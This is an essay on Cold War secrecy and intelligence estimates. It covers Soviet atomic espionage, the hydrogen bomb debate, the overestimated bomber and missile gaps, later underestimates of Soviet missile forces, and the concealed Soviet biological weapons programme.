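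Flerov could learn something from this silence because he knew that physicists had been publishing on fission as fast as they could before they all stopped. Even his own discovery had drawn no response from America. Igor Golovin, a colleague of the Soviet programme's scientific director, later said that this lack of response helped convince the Soviets that the Americans were working on a bomb, according to a passage quoted by the bookseller JF Ptak Science Books. A rival that had never published would not have given such a signal by staying quiet.

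Flerov correctly inferred from the missing papers that governments had taken fission seriously enough to hide it, but he could not tell from them how far anyone had got. German journals were publishing as little about fission as American ones, yet the German research effort never became an industrial project. If he had used the same evidence to estimate when each country would have a bomb, he would have been badly wrong about Germany.

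Shamberg judges that Flerov's letter decided nothing by itself and only added to numerous reports from Soviet agents. The silence may have mattered more to the intelligence service. Leonid Kvasnikov, who ran scientific espionage for the Soviet secret police, noticed the same gap and told his officers abroad to find out where the research was going on.

Soviet scientists had also reacted to published news. In May 1940 the *New York Times* ran a front-page article about uranium research at Columbia, with speculation about a big German effort. George Vernadsky, a historian at Yale, sent the clipping to his father, a prominent Soviet geochemist. Plokhy traces the first Soviet uranium commission to that clipping. The elder Vernadsky and two colleagues told the government in July that foreigners were "feverishly working" on the problem and that the Soviet Union must not fall behind.

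### What the spies passed on

Soviet spies soon supplied much better information. In September 1941 Donald Maclean, an official at the British Foreign Office, reported that a British committee thought it possible to develop a bomb in two years. Later reports came from inside the Manhattan Project and its Canadian branch. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, an essay on what this history might mean for AI, describes several of the sources:

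| Spy | What he passed on |
|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist on the British team | Bomb design, including a sketch with dimensions, and data on separating uranium-235 |
| Ted Hall, a physicist who volunteered to spy at 19 | Methods of separating uranium-235 and other technical reports |
| David Greenglass | A physical sample of part of a plutonium bomb's trigger |
| Alan Nunn May | Data on a reactor in Canada and 162 micrograms of uranium-235 |
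| Russell McNutt | Plant designs for Oak Ridge, where the project enriched uranium |

The historians John Earl Haynes and Harvey Klehr and the former KGB officer Alexander Vassiliev put the total at about 10,000 pages of technical material. Fewer than one in a thousand of the project's employees were Soviet spies.

The most valuable secret was the implosion design. A bomb needs a critical mass, which is enough fuel to sustain a chain reaction. This mass falls with the square of the fuel's density, so doubling the density cuts it to a quarter. In an implosion bomb, explosives around a ball of plutonium squeeze it until it becomes critical. The simpler "gun" design fires one piece of uranium-235 into another, but it does not work with plutonium. Britain and America had bought up most of the world's high-quality uranium ore, and the Soviets would have needed more time and money to separate enough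 uranium-235 from their poor ore. They could still make plutonium from that ore, so the stolen design helped them get around the shortage.

The Soviet Union received the design of the American plutonium bomb from two spies. A single copy might have been an FBI trap, and the leaders of the Soviet project had reason to think they would be executed if the first test failed. The second source made a hoax much less likely. The Soviets copied the American design for their first test, in August 1949.

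American codebreakers exposed Fuchs that year through Venona, a project to decrypt Soviet intelligence cables. The cables described a source with the cover names "Charles" and "Rest", and investigators matched the details to Fuchs's background and movements. By then he was working at Harwell, the British atomic research laboratory. A British security officer questioned him several times without mentioning the cables, and let him believe he might keep his job if he confessed. He confessed in January 1950. Venona identified Hall too, but he admitted nothing. The Americans would not reveal in court that they could read Soviet messages, so they never prosecuted him.

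Historians disagree about how much time the spies saved. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995) reports that David Holloway, who wrote the standard history of the Soviet programme, thinks the Soviet Union could have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without espionage. This implies that the spies saved two to three years. Michael Gordin, another historian, doubts that they saved any time, because Soviet scientists checked the stolen data so laboriously, though he agrees that the data greatly reduced their uncertainty. Holloway's estimate seems more plausible, since checking a design is usually easier than inventing one, but it can't be tested.

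### Moscow knew and did not hurry

For more than three years, good espionage neither calmed the Soviet leaders nor made them hurry. If ignorance of a rival were the main source of race pressure, the espionage should have calmed them or, if the truth was alarming, made them hurry as soon as they learned it.

Stalin dismissed the first reports as disinformation meant to draw resources away from the war. In March 1942 his secret police chief, Lavrenti Beria, signed a letter telling him that Britain was working on uranium bombs in great secrecy. The Soviet government ordered uranium mining in November, and in February 1943 it set up an atomic project under the physicist Igor Kurchatov. In April 1944 his laboratory had 74 employees, 25 of them scientists. Five months later, Kurchatov's letter to Beria (1944) contrasted the "colossal" effort abroad with a Soviet situation that "remains completely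 unsatisfactory". A Soviet intelligence officer recalled that Beria still suspected the reports were a trick to make the country waste money.

On 20 August 1945, two weeks after the United States bombed Hiroshima, Stalin put Beria in charge of a special committee with power over every ministry the Soviet bomb project needed. "Ask for whatever you like," Stalin told Kurchatov. By 1950 the CIA thought as many as 460,000 people might be working on it.

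The war explains part of the delay, because the Soviet Union had little to spare for physics while it was fighting off an invasion. But Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the crash programme began only in August. Holloway argues that Stalin and his ministers had not understood what the bomb would mean for world politics. They could also suspect that a spy's report had been planted, and they hurried only after the destruction of Hiroshima left no doubt that the bomb worked.

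Accurate knowledge was sometimes reassuring. Moscow knew from Fuchs that the Americans had only 9 bombs in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 56 in 1948, too few to seriously threaten a country as big as the Soviet Union. This made it easier for Soviet diplomats to take a hard line, but the Soviet bomb project did not slow down. Stalin feared the American monopoly, and he was correctly informed that it existed. Holloway doubts that officially telling Stalin about the bomb before its use, as Bohr had wanted, would have helped, because Stalin would still have wanted his own.

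Spying also damaged relations once the other side found out. Nunn May's exposure in 1946 may have made Americans less willing to place atomic weapons under international control. A rival that steals information may end up better informed but less trusted, so espionage is a poor substitute for voluntary transparency.

### The hydrogen bomb decision

American officials knew much less about the Soviet Union than Soviet officials knew about the United States. After the Soviet Union surprised them by testing an atomic bomb in 1949, they argued about whether to develop a hydrogen bomb, which uses a fission bomb to make hydrogen nuclei fuse and can be hundreds of times as powerful. The government's scientific advisers, under J. Robert Oppenheimer, opposed it. Holloway, in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets*, writes that its advocates prevailed by arguing that the Soviets, who had built the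 atomic bomb so quickly, might well be ahead. President Truman approved development on 31 January 1950. The United States had no information about Soviet work on a hydrogen bomb at the time, and got none until the first Soviet test of one in August 1953.

Fuchs's confession came too late to affect that decision, but the advocates used it to call for faster work. He had attended discussions of the hydrogen bomb at Los Alamos and might have given the Soviets a head start. In May 1952 the physicist Hans Bethe disputed this in a memorandum to the head of the Atomic Energy Commission. He argued that work done in 1950 had shown every important point of the early American programme to be wrong, so a Soviet team that followed Fuchs's information would have failed in the same way. He also did not think that hard work on the old ideas would lead directly to the workable design that Edward Teller and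 Stanislaw Ulam had found in 1951.

Teller replied that the Soviets might have advanced much further than the Americans. He thought someone could have reached the new design by modifying the old ideas. He also feared that Fuchs had disclosed radiation implosion, which was central to the new design and uses radiation from an exploding fission bomb to compress other material. Los Alamos scientists had discussed it in 1946 with Fuchs present.

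German Goncharov, a Russian weapons scientist, later studied the dispute using a Russian presidential archive closed to foreign scholars. Holloway reports that Goncharov's findings support Bethe on the main question. Intelligence from America first interested the Soviets in a hydrogen bomb, but Fuchs did not give them a workable design. The Soviets worked on a version of Teller's failed early design until the beginning of 1954, and only then found their equivalent of the Teller-Ulam idea. The bomb they tested in 1953 used a different design of their own.

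But Teller was right that Fuchs had passed on radiation implosion, though Fuchs later told the FBI that he had not. Soviet scientists did not see the idea's importance in the late 1940s, and neither did Teller or Ulam until about March 1951. Bethe and Teller were each partly right in their argument about a programme that neither could observe.

The advocates' fear of falling behind was exaggerated but not absurd. Goncharov concludes that in 1950 the Soviet Union had as many ideas for nuclear weapons as the United States, partly through espionage. The Americans correctly assumed that the Soviets were working on the problem, but were wrong to think they might be well ahead. Soviet scientists found the crucial idea about three years after Teller and Ulam.

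Soviet leaders watched the American work closely and responded to it. In October 1945 the London *Times* reported a physicist's claim that a bomb a hundred times as powerful as those used on Japan could now be built. Goncharov writes in *Physics Today* (1996) that such news unnerved the directors of the Soviet project. Within four days of Truman's decision, the special committee met to discuss a Soviet hydrogen bomb, and on 26 February the government ordered further work (Goncharov, *Thermonuclear Milestones*, 1996). The Soviets were reacting to a public announcement, whereas Truman had acted partly on a guess about a programme he could not see. They might have built a hydrogen bomb anyway, because their work had begun years earlier, but Holloway finds that Truman's decision and the American tests of 1952 and 1954 made that work more urgent.

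## How the United States overestimated Soviet bombers and missiles

In the hydrogen bomb debate, American officials argued about whether the Soviet Union was ahead, but with bombers and missiles they had to estimate the size of any Soviet lead. The intelligence agencies forecast Soviet forces in National Intelligence Estimates, which give the agencies' joint judgment and record any dissents. The government has since declassified many of them, so researchers can compare the forecasts with what the Soviet Union deployed.

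### The bomber gap

*Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, by Bird and Bird, reprints a CIA history of the episode by Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter and a chapter on it by the journalist Fred Kaplan. According to Kaplan, American attachés in Moscow saw between 12 and 20 Bisons, a new long-range bomber, at an air show rehearsal in April 1954. In July 1955 they counted 28. Air Force intelligence assumed that the Soviets had built about twice as many as they flew. Some analysts later suspected that the same planes had circled back and flown past twice, but nobody has confirmed it.

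To forecast future numbers, Air Force analysts worked out the factory's floor space, partly from German wartime photographs. They assumed that it ran two shifts, that its workers would get steadily faster, and that the Soviets would build a second factory. They predicted about 500 bombers by the early 1960s. American targeting studies suggested that Moscow would need roughly the same number to attack the United States.

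CIA economists under Edward Proctor tested the Air Force forecast against tail numbers in the attachés' photographs. They found planes numbered 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but none from 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. The factory was apparently building in batches of five, while the forecast required batches of ten. The Air Force replied that the sample was too small. By February 1960 the joint estimate put the Soviet force at only 135 heavy bombers for the middle of that year.

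Kaplan argues that the agencies gave up the bomber forecast but still believed that Moscow wanted a huge force aimed at the United States. After the Soviets launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, analysts could suppose that Moscow had switched to missiles. According to Kaplan, the Air Force simply changed "bombers" to "ICBMs" (intercontinental ballistic missiles) and kept the number 500. The declassified estimates do not show where the number came from.

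### "Could build" and "will build"

In March 1957 the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities and Probable Programs in the Guided Missile Field* described missiles as a field where "positive intelligence is minimal". The Soviets announced a successful ICBM test that August and launched two satellites in the autumn. According to the CIA briefing *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles* (1957), by December U.S. intelligence agencies had moved the likely date of the first operational Soviet ICBMs from 1960–61 to between mid-1958 and mid-1959.

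The full forecast, the CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957), rested heavily on four launches from a new test range, two of which had put the satellites into orbit. The Joint Staff's intelligence representative thought that the other two had also been satellite tests, and that the test programme for a specific ICBM had not yet begun. His colleagues expected the Soviets to have up to ten prototype missiles by mid-1959 at the latest. They thought the Soviets could have 100 about a year after the first ten, and 500 two or at most three years after the first ten. They wrote that they had chosen 500 "arbitrarily" to define a substantial force.

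The agencies repeated the warning in August 1958. In a footnote to the estimate published in the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*, they explained that the figures of 100 and 500 ICBMs were what the Soviets could build, not forecasts of what they would probably have. The agencies also had no direct evidence that the Soviets were preparing to produce or deploy ICBMs. They first forecast a probable force in February 1960, in the estimate published as the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*.

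| Date of estimate | Type of claim | Soviet ICBM force |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Could build | 100 missiles between mid-1959 and mid-1960; 500 between mid-1960 and mid-1962 |
| August 1958 | Could build | 100 missiles in 1960; 500 in 1961 or 1962 |
| November 1959 | No forecast of force size | First operational missiles assumed by January 1960 |
| February 1960 | Will probably build | 35 launchers in mid-1960; 140–200 in mid-1961; 250–350 in mid-1962; 350–450 in mid-1963 |
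| August 1960 (CIA's figures) | Will probably build | 150 launchers in mid-1961; 400 in mid-1963 |
| June 1961 | Probably has and will build | 50–100 launchers in mid-1961; 100–200 in mid-1962; 150–300 in mid-1963 |
| September 1961 | Has now | 10–25 launchers |
| **Actual force** | | **4 launchers in mid-1960; 4 in mid-1961; 38 in mid-1962; 91 in mid-1963** |

The actual figures come from a later CIA analysis that Parkinson and Potter cite. The February 1960 forecast for mid-1961 was at least 35 times too high. In June 1961 the agencies were estimating a force that already existed, and their lowest figure was still more than 12 times the true one. The actual count cannot disprove the "could build" figures, because a country may be able to build 500 missiles and choose not to.

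Public debate confused what the Soviets could do with what they intended to do. Neil McElroy, the secretary of defense, testified in 1959 that the Soviets "could" soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. In January 1960 his successor, Thomas Gates, told Congress that there was no gap, because the intelligence agencies now looked at what the Soviets intended to do rather than what they could do. Many senators suspected a trick. When Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, appeared before them a week later, Lyndon Johnson opened the hearing by demanding to know why the basis for the estimates had changed.

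In June 1961 Roger Hilsman, who ran the State Department's intelligence bureau, argued that policymakers needed to know the largest force the Soviets could have, as well as the most probable one. He was in effect asking to bring back the old planning figure, this time alongside the best estimate. He put the largest possible force at 200 launchers, 50 times the real number.

### Filling in what nobody could see

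The CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), the June estimate, sets out the reasoning in unusual detail, starting with flight tests, which American sensors could follow. Sherman Kent, who chaired the board that produced the estimates, had drafted a briefing note that February, preserved in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970). He thought the agencies stood on "reasonably firm ground" on testing and performance, but that the evidence on production and deployment was so poor that they would have preferred to give no numbers. They gave them because the weapon was so important.

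The analysts based their production estimate partly on Khrushchev's claim in early 1959 that series production was beginning. The 1960 update of the missile estimate, also titled *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles* and published by the State Department, explains that the successful and increasingly frequent tests made this claim credible. The analysts then imagined a single large factory making 10 to 15 missiles a month by mid-1960. It would have built 200 to 300 by mid-1961, leaving 125 to 200 for military use after tests and space launches. They had not found such a factory, and their calculation could not show how many missiles Moscow had ordered.

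The analysts also asked how many missiles Moscow would want. They calculated that about 50 launchers could threaten the 25 main American urban areas, and about 100 could severely damage the bases of Strategic Air Command (SAC), the American nuclear bomber force. These calculations relied on American assumptions about how much damage was enough and how certain an attacker would want to be. The analysts admitted that the results did not reveal Soviet goals, but still treated them as support for the view that Moscow would aim for several hundred launchers.

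Analysts had examined about 100 suspected launch sites, rejected most of them and confirmed none outside the test range. They thought the Soviets probably had at least two to four working sites, typically with four to six launchers each, which gives 8 to 24 launchers. Their June estimate was 50 to 100, which they justified partly by their judgment of what American intelligence "is likely to have missed". Most of the estimate was therefore an allowance for launchers that nobody had seen. Three months later the agencies cut their figure to 10–25, almost exactly the range that the June evidence supported without the allowance.

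Soviet secrecy raised the analysts' best estimate of the threat, whereas secrecy in the earlier planning example made a government prepare for a larger threat without changing its best estimate. The analysts expected a large programme, and because the Soviets hid things well, finding no sign of one did little to change their minds.

Their expectation was wrong because the first Soviet ICBM, which Americans called the SS-6, was impractical to deploy in large numbers. It was about twice as bulky as the American Atlas, needed a railway line, and used fuel that could not stay in it for long. According to a 1968 CIA talking paper included in the same CIA history, the agencies later concluded that Moscow had decided in 1958 to deploy only a few and continue developing better missiles. But the Soviets kept testing the SS-6, and analysts took the tests as a sign that Moscow would deploy it widely.

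The analysts considered contrary evidence. In August 1959 a panel of outside missile experts noted that the Soviets had carried out 25 tests, when it had expected 30 to 40 by then. It concluded that the programme was "deliberate", and the agencies stopped believing in a crash effort. But the panel thought the Soviets could still have as many as 400 to 500 missiles ready by late 1962. Roland Inlow, a CIA missile analyst, calculated that a force of 500 would take up to 500,000 construction workers, and nobody could find any trace of such a workforce.

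Some American estimates were sound despite Soviet secrecy. The State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (September 1961) reports that the new information that discredited the ICBM figure "strongly supports" the existing figure for medium-range missiles. The Soviets guarded those missiles closely too, but American sensors had tracked far more of their test flights, and Moscow did deploy them in large numbers.

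### What each service believed

| Agency | Launchers in mid-1961, as estimated in August 1960 | Launchers in mid-1961, as estimated in June 1961 | Launchers in mid-1963, as estimated in June 1961 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force | 200 | at least 120 | 550 |
| State Department | between 150 and 200 | 75–125 | 200–450 |
| CIA (in June, the main estimate) | 150 | 50–100 | 150–300 |
| Army and Navy | 50 | "a few" | 100–200 |
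| **Actual force** | **4** | **4** | **91** |

The CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) also includes the August 1960 figures for the CIA and the armed services. The order of the estimates fits the services' budget interests, since the Air Force would own any new American ICBMs and the Army and Navy competed with it for money.

Some Air Force reasoning was almost impossible to refute. In the June 1961 estimate, the Air Force's intelligence chief treated Soviet secrecy as a sign of how much Moscow valued its missiles. He listed six areas where he saw good evidence of deployment and about 20 more under study. If some of these turned out to be mistakes, he wrote, "undoubtedly others will be identified to replace them". Strategic Air Command's own intelligence officers even gave briefings about missiles hidden in barn silos and medieval monasteries.

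Some people outside the government also had an interest in the estimates. In the summer of 1958 Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, which made the Atlas missile, learned that the CIA had counted only six Soviet ICBM tests. In his company's experience, a missile needed at least 20 tests before it was ready. The low count was good evidence against the forecast, but Lanphier concluded that CIA staff were hiding tests from their director. He and Senator Stuart Symington, a former secretary of the Air Force, took the charge to Dulles. An interagency committee investigated and found no evidence for it.

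The Army and Navy were nearly right about 1961, and they had good reasons for their view, though it also suited their interests. They argued that such a bulky missile needed launch sites too big to hide, and that the Soviets usually built a prototype site at the test range first, which they had only recently done for this missile. But the two services came to this view late. Kaplan dates their low figures to February 1960, but in the declassified text from that month, both services still projected about 140 launchers for mid-1961. Kaplan's figures match the August estimate.

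Self-interest explains the differences between the services' estimates better than it explains the error they shared. The CIA and the State Department had no missiles to buy, yet both gave estimates that were far too high, and the State Department's was higher than the CIA's. If the CIA had an interest, it was in proving that it could analyse military questions better than the Air Force, which gave it a reason to challenge high figures.

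### Khrushchev's bluff

On 5 February 1959 Khrushchev announced that the Soviet Union had "organized the mass production of intercontinental ballistic missiles". That June, Proctor and Inlow accepted this as fact in a CIA paper. They had some reason to believe it, since American analysts had noted when the Soviets announced their first ICBM test in 1957 that Soviet claims of this kind usually rested on real achievements, and the tests that followed were real.

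Khrushchev's missile claims were believed because nobody could check them. A visitor allowed to tour the launch sites would have found four launchers. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, reported that the great missile force was a pretence. The US intelligence estimate of June 1961 still put the force at 50 to 100 launchers, although a footnote gave very similar information from secret sources, in which Soviet officers dismissed claims of "hundreds" of missiles as "idle talk".

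The bluff brought Khrushchev few identifiable gains. In the winter of 1958–59 he gave the Western powers six months to accept his terms on Germany, but they stood together and he let the deadline pass. The United States started or sped up about a dozen strategic attack programmes after Sputnik and the first Soviet ICBM test, and it deployed its first ICBMs in 1959. Bird and Bird judge that the real gap favoured the United States by 1961, and probably as early as 1959.

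The bluff collapsed during the Berlin crisis of 1961. Photographs from the new Corona satellites, together with Penkovsky's reports, led the agencies to cut their estimate on 21 September. Four days later Joseph Alsop, a columnist who had promoted the missile gap, published the gist of the new figures, and in October the deputy secretary of defense, Roswell Gilpatric, spoke publicly of American superiority. Khrushchev now faced a larger American programme, and his imaginary force no longer seemed to balance it. Many historians see the missiles he sent to Cuba in 1962 partly as an attempt to close the gap quickly. According to the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63* (1963), American estimators in March 1963 saw no sign that Moscow was trying to match American numbers, but they expected it to offset them by other means.

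Boasting may still have seemed sensible in 1959. The Soviet Union had only a handful of launchers, so it had reason to fear looking weak, and admitting this might have invited pressure. But the boasts also gave advocates of American missiles some of their best evidence.

### What the estimates caused

The 1968 talking paper states that the estimates contributed to the missile gap crisis "but they did not cause it". It attributes the crisis to the Soviet surge in missiles and space flight from the summer of 1957, and to public comparisons between forecast Soviet forces and planned American ones. Howard Stoertz, who had been a Soviet specialist on the staff that produced the estimates, wrote the paper for possible use with the incoming Nixon administration. He had reason to protect the agencies' reputation, but he conceded that they had "grossly overestimated" the Soviet force.

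The timing supports him in part. In September 1957, before Sputnik and the December estimate, an Air Force panel was already warning that the Soviets might be able to destroy most American nuclear forces by 1963. The United States was also already developing the Atlas missile. Sputnik would have frightened Americans without any secret forecast. But the estimates, unlike the satellite, indicated how many missiles to expect and when the danger would peak, and critics could compare these figures with the published American programme.

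Election politics and American secrecy both spread the alarm. Symington and other Democrats, including Johnson and John F. Kennedy, attacked Eisenhower's defence policy before the 1960 election. According to Kaplan, most of the Democrats heard only the Air Force's figures and did not know that U-2 spy planes were flying over the Soviet Union. Analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, lost access to the joint estimates after 1958, when the forecasts peaked. They tested their conclusions against Soviet attacks with 150 or 250 missiles and thought these numbers were cautious.

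Eisenhower had seen more of the evidence and was calmer. When the missile gap became an issue, he had an aide find out what had happened to the bomber gap. The aide reported that the forecast had relied on a second factory that the Soviets never built, and Eisenhower felt safe resisting the new scare. But he could not share the secret intelligence that might have persuaded his critics.

The Minuteman, a smaller ICBM kept in an underground silo, is the strongest evidence against blaming the build-up on the overestimate. The Air Force put the first ones on alert in October 1962 and reached 1,000 in 1967, so it deployed the whole force after the agencies had disproved the gap. Matching the Soviet Union would not have required that many even if the earlier estimates had been right. In June 1961 the agencies expected the Soviets to have 200 to 400 launchers in mid-1964, and only the Air Force's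 estimate of 850 came close to 1,000.

The inflated figures probably had more influence on the programme's early pace. In March 1961, six months before the revised estimate, Kennedy asked Congress to expand Minuteman production capacity. By June, American analysts were counting on large numbers of protected missile sites from 1963. The State Department's *September 1961*, a list of documents, records that General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force, submitted his recommendations on nuclear forces for 1963–67 three days before the revised estimate appeared. Gresham, in a popular history, reports that SAC's commander wanted some 10,000 Minutemen. If so, the government refused most of his request.

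Bird and Bird write that the corrected estimate gave officials reason to rethink weapons purchases in 1962 and 1963. Officials could have stopped well short of 1,000 missiles but did not. The earlier overestimate helps explain why the buildup was so hurried, and perhaps why a large programme had become hard to cut, but nobody can say how many of the 1,000 missiles were built because of it.

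## Cases where secrecy led to underestimates or to no race

American analysts have also greatly underestimated secret Soviet programmes, including one for the same kind of missile they had just overestimated. These errors suggest that secrecy does not reliably push estimates up.

### The first Soviet atomic bomb

In the late 1940s the CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates had the job of predicting when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) follows its forecasts from report to report.

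| Date of forecast | Earliest date for a bomb | Most probable date |
|---|---|---|
| October 1946 | 1950 | between 1950 and 1953 |
| December 1947 | 1951 | none given, but probably not before 1953 |
| July 1948 | mid-1950 | mid-1953 |
| 24 August 1949 | mid-1950 | mid-1953 |
| **Actual first test** | **29 August 1949** | |

Five days before the Soviet test, the office still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date, almost four years too late. Its analysts had so little contact with scientific intelligence that they repeated this estimate about three weeks after the test, according to the National Security Archive. President Truman announced the Soviet bomb three days later. British intelligence forecast January 1951, which was closer but still too late.

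The Soviets published nothing useful about their atomic research, so American analysts, many of whom had worked on the Manhattan Project, based their estimates on the uranium supply. Soviet ore was poor, often only 1 or 2 percent uranium, and prewar geological surveys suggested there was little of it.

In December 1946, a chemical engineer in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that his plant was making very pure calcium, which chemists can use to extract uranium metal from ore. By January it was shipping 30 tons a month, while the United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. The CIA calculated that this was enough to produce up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. But in June 1947 its analysts decided that the Soviets could not be running such a large programme, because they did not have the ore. The Soviets were already mining deposits in the Urals that the analysts did not know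 about.

Steury also quotes a worst case from that June report, in which the analysts wrote that if the Soviets moved as fast as the Americans had, they could not have a bomb before January 1950. The Soviets had one four months earlier, so even a deliberate worst case was too optimistic. The analysts trusted a figure from geology and so were much more certain than they should have been, which is why secrecy did not raise their estimates as it did in the earlier planning example.

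After the test, estimates rose sharply. *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, a CIA memorandum of July 1948, predicted that the Soviets would have no more than 50 bombs in 1955, even if they completed the first in 1950. By April 1950 the CIA expected them to have 200 by mid-1954. Much of that correction was justified, as Garthoff calls the new figure only somewhat inflated. But in August 1950 another CIA paper credited the Soviets with 25 bombs ready for use, when they had no ready stockpile. The earlier low forecasts had given Washington little reason to hurry, but their failure strengthened the case for the hydrogen bomb.

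### Wohlstetter's count

By the early 1970s, many American scholars and officials believed that their government habitually exaggerated Soviet forces and built up its own in response. Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist at the University of Chicago, attacked this belief in 1974. He presented his evidence more fully in a 1976 essay, which Zarate and Sokolski (2009) reprint in *Nuclear Heuristics*.

Wohlstetter collected all the long-range predictions of Soviet missile and bomber numbers that he could find in the defense secretaries' annual statements to Congress from 1962 to 1972. He chose these because they were precise enough to be proved wrong and because the secretaries used them to justify their budgets. He compared them with what the Soviets deployed. The middle of the predicted range was above the true number in only two of the 51 predictions, and the top of the range reached it in only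 nine.

Some critics granted that the forecasts were low but thought they had improved. Wohlstetter answered with a hypothetical forecaster who predicts every year that a rival will add 10 missiles, while the rival adds 100. In the first year, he predicts a total of 10 and the actual total is 100. In the tenth year, he can already count 900, so he predicts 910 and the actual total is 1,000. His forecast is now 91 percent of the actual total, but he still predicts only a tenth of the new missiles. When Wohlstetter excluded the silos that analysts already knew about, he found that they had predicted only about a third of the new ones, and that their predictions were getting worse.

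The declassified estimates support him on long-range forecasts of ICBMs. The table's 1963 forecasts come from two estimates published by the State Department, *Soviet Military Capabilities and Policies, 1962–1967* (1963) and *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (1963). The later forecasts and the actual numbers come from Garthoff.

| Date of estimate | Forecast for | ICBM launchers forecast | Actual number |
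|---|---|---|---|
| March 1963 | mid-1964 | 250–325 | 209 |
| October 1963 | mid-1965 | 250–350 | 209 |
| October 1963 | mid-1969 | 400–700 | 858 |
| October 1964 | mid-1970 | 400–700 | 1,371 |
| October 1965 | mid-1970 | 500–800 | 1,371 |
| October 1966 | mid-1976 | 800–1,200 | 1,601 |

The figure of 858 looks low, because Garthoff also counts nearly 700 launchers in mid-1967 and 1,371 in mid-1970, but a higher figure would mean the forecast missed by even more. In October 1963 the same analysts' estimates were somewhat too high for 1965 and too low for 1969. By then American satellites could photograph silos under construction, so the analysts knew roughly what the Soviets had but not what they planned.

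Where American intelligence analysts lacked information, they relied on a theory, as they had during the missile gap, but this time the theory was reassuring. In their October 1963 estimate, they still saw no Soviet attempt to match the number of American missiles. They thought Moscow wanted enough missiles to deter an attack and would spend the rest of its money elsewhere. The introduction to the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development, 1960-72* concludes that they failed to recognise how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to catch up.

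Wohlstetter thought that embarrassment over the missile gap had also pushed the forecasts down. In January 1964 Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, warned Congress that recent estimates of Soviet ICBMs had consistently been too high. He gave this warning with a forecast for 1967 whose midpoint turned out to be 120 silos too low. McNamara was resisting the armed services' requests for money at the time, so low figures suited him. Even Air Force intelligence gradually lowered its estimate toward the common one, and the two fully agreed in 1967, just after the Soviets had added about 380 silos in a year.

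### The critics' reply

George Kistiakowsky, who had been President Eisenhower's science adviser, answered Wohlstetter in The New York Review of Books in March 1979. He argued that the Soviet threat had seldom exceeded the worst-case estimates and had usually been smaller. His main example was missile defence. Through the 1960s Pentagon officials repeatedly mistook Soviet installations for parts of a nationwide antimissile system, including a network of sites that CIA experts gradually recognised as ordinary air defences. Garthoff reports that estimates in the late 1960s allowed for as many as 7,000 Soviet antimissile launchers. The Soviets built one system, around Moscow, and a treaty later limited it to 100 launchers.

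The Pentagon used the supposed Soviet defences to justify putting several warheads on each American missile, each aimed at a different target. Such missiles could threaten Soviet silos as well as get past defences. High forecasts of Soviet defences therefore pushed the United States into an arms race even though its forecasts of Soviet missile numbers were low.

Kistiakowsky conceded that American intelligence had significantly underestimated the build-up of Soviet silos for several years. Wohlstetter counted only launchers and bombers, so the 51 predictions he studied do not cover antimissile defences. They are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the same few offices made them about the same forces, and one wrong idea about Soviet aims could have made most of them wrong. Wohlstetter did refute the claim that American officials always exaggerated. When Morton Halperin and Jeremy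 Stone protested that nobody believed anything so extreme, he quoted Stone's own statement that the Defense Department "invariably exaggerates the Soviet threat".

Garthoff writes that the low forecasts heightened concern when the Soviet force kept growing, and that this concern fed a "second missile gap" alarm in the 1970s and early 1980s. Many Americans feared during those years that Soviet missiles could destroy American ones in their silos. Podvig, in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), finds that this fear rested on a serious overestimate of what the Soviet missiles could do.

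### Biological weapons

The two superpowers misjudged each other's biological weapons programmes in different directions. On 25 November 1969 President Nixon publicly ended the American programme to develop biological weapons for attack. At about the same time, Soviet leaders, who had run a smaller programme since the 1920s, decided to begin a huge one, as Zilinskas (2016) recounts in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*. The new programme would use genetic engineering to make bacteria and viruses better suited to war than natural strains. The Soviet Union also joined the 1972 convention, which bans such weapons but does not provide for routine inspections.

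Western governments suspected that the Soviets were cheating but did not realise how large the programme was. Besides five military sites, nearly 50 institutes and factories worked on biological weapons under civilian cover, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia*. Some belonged to the Academy of Sciences or the health and agriculture ministries, and others to Biopreparat, supposedly a pharmaceutical organisation. Outsiders learned the full extent only when senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992.

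One major warning had come in April 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some American scientists found the story plausible. A laboratory that grows anthrax for a weapon can look much like one that grows it for a vaccine, and satellite images could not show how many germ cultures were hidden inside. Soviet leaders kept up the concealment even as Mikhail Gorbachev promoted openness. Documents posted by the National Security Archive show that his foreign and defence ministers knew about it and discussed it.

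Many Soviet officials believed that the Americans had never really ended their biological weapons programme, and the United States had itself encouraged this belief. Garthoff (2000), in *Polyakov's Run*, describes how American intelligence fed Moscow false reports of a hidden programme through Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer who secretly worked for the FBI and the CIA. Leitenberg and Zilinskas, who wrote a long history of the Soviet programme, call the deception "a horrendous mistake". But the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* summarises them as saying that it "may have reinforced" a belief Soviet officials already held.

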